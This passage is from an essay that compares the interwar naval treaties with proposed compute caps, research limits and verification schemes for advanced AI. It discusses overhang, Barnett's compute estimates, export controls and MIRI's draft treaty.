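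Sinking a large battleship from the air remained difficult until the end of the war. *Musashi* sank in October 1944 after hits from about 19 torpedoes and 17 bombs. By the following April, the Americans had enough carriers to launch well over 300 planes to sink *Yamato*.

### A world without the treaties

Aircraft would have improved whatever the delegates at Washington had decided. The first plane to take off from *Langley*, in October 1922, had an engine of about 180 horsepower. American torpedo bombers of 1937 had about 900, and the navy's main carrier fighter of 1943 had 2,000. Armies, air forces and airlines paid for much of this progress, and none of them depended on a naval treaty. More powerful engines let planes carry heavier bombs and fly farther, so a carrier with 80 planes was bound to become more valuable eventually than a battleship with nine guns that could reach 20 miles.

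How long the change would have taken is less certain. If the battleship race had continued, the three largest navies would have had dozens of new battleships by 1930 and less money for anything else. Their fleets would also have been harder to sink than the ones they actually had, because the treaties' building holiday left them with many battleships designed before anyone took air attack seriously. If the money had run out instead, the navies might have scrapped their unfinished hulls and built a few small carriers. In either case, the US Navy would probably have had no large, fast carrier in the 1920s.

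*Ranger*, the first carrier that Congress funded as a new ship, gives a rough idea of the possible delay. She entered service almost seven years after the converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. If the first fast American carrier had arrived that much later, something like the 1929 Panama raid might have taken place in about 1936. The delay could have been shorter, since a country with no conversions might have bought a new carrier sooner. It could also have been longer, since Congress funded *Ranger* partly because the treaty gave the country an allowance to fill and *Saratoga* had shown what a carrier could do.

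Without the treaties, the Pacific war might also have been different, or might not have happened. If it had still begun in December 1941, the US Navy would have had aircraft about as good as those it actually had but, on this estimate, about five years of experience with fast carriers instead of twelve.

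## What does the naval case suggest about limits on AI?

Several writers on AI policy have cited the naval treaties as a precedent or a warning. Some proposals for slowing AI would work much as the Washington treaty did, by limiting one input that governments can measure. That input is "compute", meaning the calculations used to train a model or the chips that perform them. A cap would limit the calculations a developer could use on one model, or the chips one company or country could hold.

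Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments can control chips directly, unlike algorithms and data, and should treat the most advanced ones like enriched uranium. The naval treaties redirected military innovation, which raises the question of where AI developers would put their effort if governments controlled chips this way.

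The most detailed use of the naval precedent is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the 1922 treaty for setting limits below what navies already had, which meant scrapping ships, and for requiring governments to declare their fleets and give notice of replacements. They claim only that precedents like these show a rule is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

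Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the arms agreements of this period, including the naval treaties, restricted weapons and their use but not the spread of the underlying science. For the navies, that included the science behind the engines that made carrier aircraft steadily more powerful.

### The argument about overhang

"Overhang" is progress that builds up in inputs a pause doesn't restrict, and that developers put to use quickly when the pause ends. Suppose governments banned more capable AI models for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could train with far more compute than before, and their models might improve very suddenly. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) looked for this pattern in other technologies and found only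 a partial case, in land speed records.

A commenter under the post compared an AI pause to the naval treaties. The commenter counted 10 new American battleships and 141 new carriers after the limits ended, though most of the carriers were small escort carriers. Counting each escort carrier as 30 per cent of a large one, the commenter calculated that the carrier force had grown more than eightfold. The commenter argued that aircraft had kept improving while the navy built few ships, and that the United States then used that progress to build a far stronger fleet within a few years. The commenter expected much the same after an AI pause, with specialised chips and better software in place of aircraft.

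Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. He stopped trusting the data after talking to the naval historian who writes Naval Gazing. The figures mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also doubted that better figures would help, because an industrial country's naval tonnage depends mostly on the international situation.

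A naval writer in the same discussion argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The dates support this. The US Navy began only one carrier in the 33 months after the limits expired, and the huge expansion came only after France fell in 1940. If progress in carriers had built up under the treaties and been released when they ended, that progress should have been visible by 1938.

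Little unused progress in aircraft built up either, because the treaties never stopped navies from using better planes. Crews flew each new type from the carriers they already had.

Battleships are a better candidate for overhang. The big navies started almost no new ones for fifteen years, while boilers, engines and guns improved. Designers then used these improvements all at once. The old American battleships could make about 21 knots and the new ones about 27. But each new ship took three or four years to build, so the improvement reached the fleet gradually. A developer can train a large AI model in months, so any overhang in AI could take effect much sooner.

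### Which parts correspond

| Naval treaties | Limits on AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tonnage of one ship | Maximum computation to train one model | People can copy a finished model, but not a ship |
| Total tonnage of a fleet | Number of chips a company or country may hold | Chips have many civilian uses |
| Better aircraft and deck handling | Better algorithms | Research on algorithms needs chips, but research on aircraft did not need battleships |
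| Converting battle cruisers into carriers | Moving chips from training new models to running old ones | Conversion took years, while reassigning chips is quick |
| Rebuilding old battleships | Further training of existing models | Many existing models are already public |

Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, just as tonnage was of naval strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used in training and a model's scores on standard tests. Developers who use much more compute usually get better models, but a fixed amount of compute may not always produce the same result. Similarly, *Saratoga* could do far more damage in 1936 than in 1927 with the same tonnage and about the same number of planes.

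Captain Reeves tripled the number of aircraft on *Langley* by parking them on deck, and better algorithms similarly let AI developers get more from the same compute. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, on average. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, after about 4.2 years.

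*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2024) advises regulators to use a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a precise measure of how harmful a model might be.

The most important difference in the table is that a compute cap might slow the research on algorithms that would otherwise get round it, while the cap on battleships did nothing to slow research on aircraft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test new algorithms.

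### How much compute a new algorithm needs

Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, tried to measure this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. All of them were used in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or the earlier models these two were based on. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

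For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He needed both figures because some methods require many chips, but only briefly. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Several of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so the researchers knew the results would be identical and didn't need to train a whole model to check.

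Training the original transformer, the 2017 design on which most current language models are based, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could do as many in about 42 minutes at the rate Scher and colleagues assume for training.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. Capping operations at the number needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. These figures probably overstate the effect, since researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments or run their chips for longer. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

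This conclusion is reasonable for the innovations he studied, but his method leaves out much of the compute that research requires. Published papers rarely include failed experiments, and later researchers often use far more compute to check that a method works at scale. The catalogue also excludes secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all post-training, the later stage in which developers train models to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed little compute may have contributed much more or much less than half of the progress.

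Experiments are also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so researchers were using more compute partly because they were spending more. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, although it would still be well below what developers used to train the largest models of 2025.

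But the trends come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett thinks a strict cap on compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. Something like this happened in the navies. The treaties left aircraft unlimited and gave officers a reason to concentrate on them. In 1925, Admiral Eberle listed ways to make up for the forbidden Pacific bases, including more emphasis on carriers.

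### Did export controls make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

American export controls come closest to a test of this idea. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. To comply with the rules at the time, Nvidia gave the H800 slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training to reduce traffic over those links, so the controls did influence this part of their work.

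The rest of V3's efficiency is harder to credit to the controls. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he thinks even this share is overstated because companies tend to cite their own work. American companies also have a strong reason to use compute efficiently, since it is their largest expense.

Barnett expects the controls to have little effect on the pace of algorithmic research in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips for it. He infers this from his catalogue, not from a study of Chinese laboratories, and it doesn't show that the controls sped up their research.

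*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, attributes much of China's AI progress to the United States. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from.

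These explanations are compatible, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with as many H100s as it wanted. Japan's oxygen torpedo raises the same problem. The naval ratio gave Japan a stronger reason to develop it, but Japanese engineers had begun experimenting with oxygen in 1917, before the ratio existed.

### A draft treaty that also limits research

Early proposals for an AI treaty relied mainly on limiting compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) mainly proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. MIRI's 2025 draft, co-written by Barnett, also restricts research. Scher and colleagues argue that if governments limited only compute, AI would keep improving through better algorithms.

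The draft sets these limits on training:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The draft's upper limit is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. Developers have released many of these to the public, so governments could not scrap them as they scrapped battleships. The draft instead limits how much anyone may improve existing models, much as the Washington treaty limited the rebuilding of old ships.

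Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to train a model across many small, scattered groups of chips, and on better ways to design or manufacture AI chips. It allows research on particular uses, such as medicine and industrial automation. A naval treaty with similar rules would have banned better aircraft engines, oxygen torpedoes and Reeves's deck parking.

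Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and auditors inside organisations that might do forbidden work. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Barnett's figures suggest that enforcement would be difficult. The draft treaty requires governments to monitor groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, but about half of the innovations in his catalogue needed no more than eight. Researchers could therefore have developed those innovations on unmonitored hardware. Inspectors could learn about such work only from people.

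The draft may also have a gap in its definitions. Its rules on training methods exclude techniques, such as better prompts, that leave a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, but the commentary counts improvements in how models run as restricted research. If negotiators left this unclear, developers would have a reason to put their effort into software built around existing models, just as Japan began *Ryūjō* at 8,000 tons to stay below the definition of a carrier.

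The naval powers closed the *Ryūjō* gap only when they met again in London in 1930, eight years after signing the first treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a permanent technical body could change the compute thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if a delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would be much faster than calling a conference, but either country could veto a change that closed a loophole its own companies were using.

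### Rules for the compute that a limit frees

The AI Futures Project takes a different approach to redirection. If companies may use less compute to develop new models, the government would tell them what to do with the rest. The naval treaties had no such rule, and in the United States most of the money they saved went to taxpayers, not to carriers. The group published its plan for American companies in August 2026, after about a week's work, and calls it tentative. It has four options:

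- A temporary pause. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute. Companies might have to spend 70 per cent on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- A limit on using AI to develop AI. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
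- A maximum level of risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

The second option depends on separating safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the group doubts that a regulator could do this reliably. The group would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

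The group also looked for loopholes. A company could have a customer use its model to produce training data and then buy that data, so the plan would ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. But engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, even during a complete pause.

Overhang becomes a greater concern if the limits last for years and cover several countries, because large amounts of compute would be available for training as soon as the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder", and its earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

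According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, half as long as under the Washington treaty. During that year it would have to cooperate with measures to ensure that it could not later build superintelligence. The naval record gives little reason to expect such cooperation. Japan's Naval General Staff asked for designs for *Yamato* two months before Japan gave notice.

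A rapid build-up after leaving an agreement would probably be easier in AI than it was for the navies. The battleship holiday left Britain short of factories for heavy guns and armour, but an AI agreement that let companies keep serving customers would keep chip factories and data centres busy. Inspectors could require slow links between chips, so that the chips could still run models but large-scale training would be impractical. A government that left the agreement could probably replace those links much faster than Britain could rebuild its turret factories.

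### Counting ships and counting computation

The naval treaties had no inspectors and could do without them largely because battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide", as the political scientist Robert Farley puts it in 19FortyFive's *Asia’s Arms Race*. A battleship also took years to build, so rivals had time to respond.

The largest data centres are similarly conspicuous because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

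Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, since the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. Foreign navies had a milder version of this problem, because they could count another country's cruisers but could not check their weight. The problem is much worse in AI because a developer can finish training within months and move the trained model elsewhere as a file.

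*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, but would not cap them. Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Inspectors who see more can give more assurance but also learn more secrets. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more violations but also reveal more that a country wanted to hide. If governments limit access to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspections.

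Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. A ban on underground tests needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year therefore left out underground tests, and both countries moved their testing underground and continued for decades. If an AI treaty also left out what was hard to verify, developers would probably move to research on small groups of chips.

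Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failures, though weaker earlier ones did. Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system. Baker concludes that checking large-scale training on specialised chips could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software, and governments would first need a limited system in operation.

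His case is convincing for large data centres, where inspectors would have physical equipment to examine, but it does not extend to algorithms. It also does not settle whether limiting compute would reduce the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes compute limits for military AI only if research confirms a strong link between less compute and less risk.

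### How much failure a treaty could tolerate

The naval treaties achieved much of their purpose despite cheating and redirection, because the three largest navies still stopped building battleships for years.

Similar failures would defeat the purpose of the MIRI draft. Its premise is that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues write that a breakout must not happen even once. By that standard, an AI treaty that worked as well as the Washington treaty would fail. The standard is lower for the other two proposals. The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to reduce risk by gaining time, and Daley's agreement is meant to give warning, so either could be worthwhile even if some research escaped it.

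The politics are also different. The Washington treaty left Japan stronger than any rival in its own waters, and Farley doubts that the United States would offer China anything similar in an agreement on conventional weapons. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Tripartite Arms Control* quotes Maurer and Maurer, who studied the treaty as a model for nuclear talks with China and Russia and concluded that today's conditions resemble the 1930s more than the early 1920s.

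Lamberth and Scharre give reasons to think these arguments apply to AI, although neither was made about it. They find that arms control is more likely to succeed when few countries need to agree and when the weapon is not especially valuable. The United States and China lead AI development by a wide margin, so an agreement could begin with two countries instead of five. But AI has great military and commercial value. Daley adds that a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to accept monitoring.

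Congress helped end the naval race of 1921 by refusing to keep paying for it. Private companies pay for most AI development with money from customers and investors, so a legislature could not stop it just by refusing to spend.
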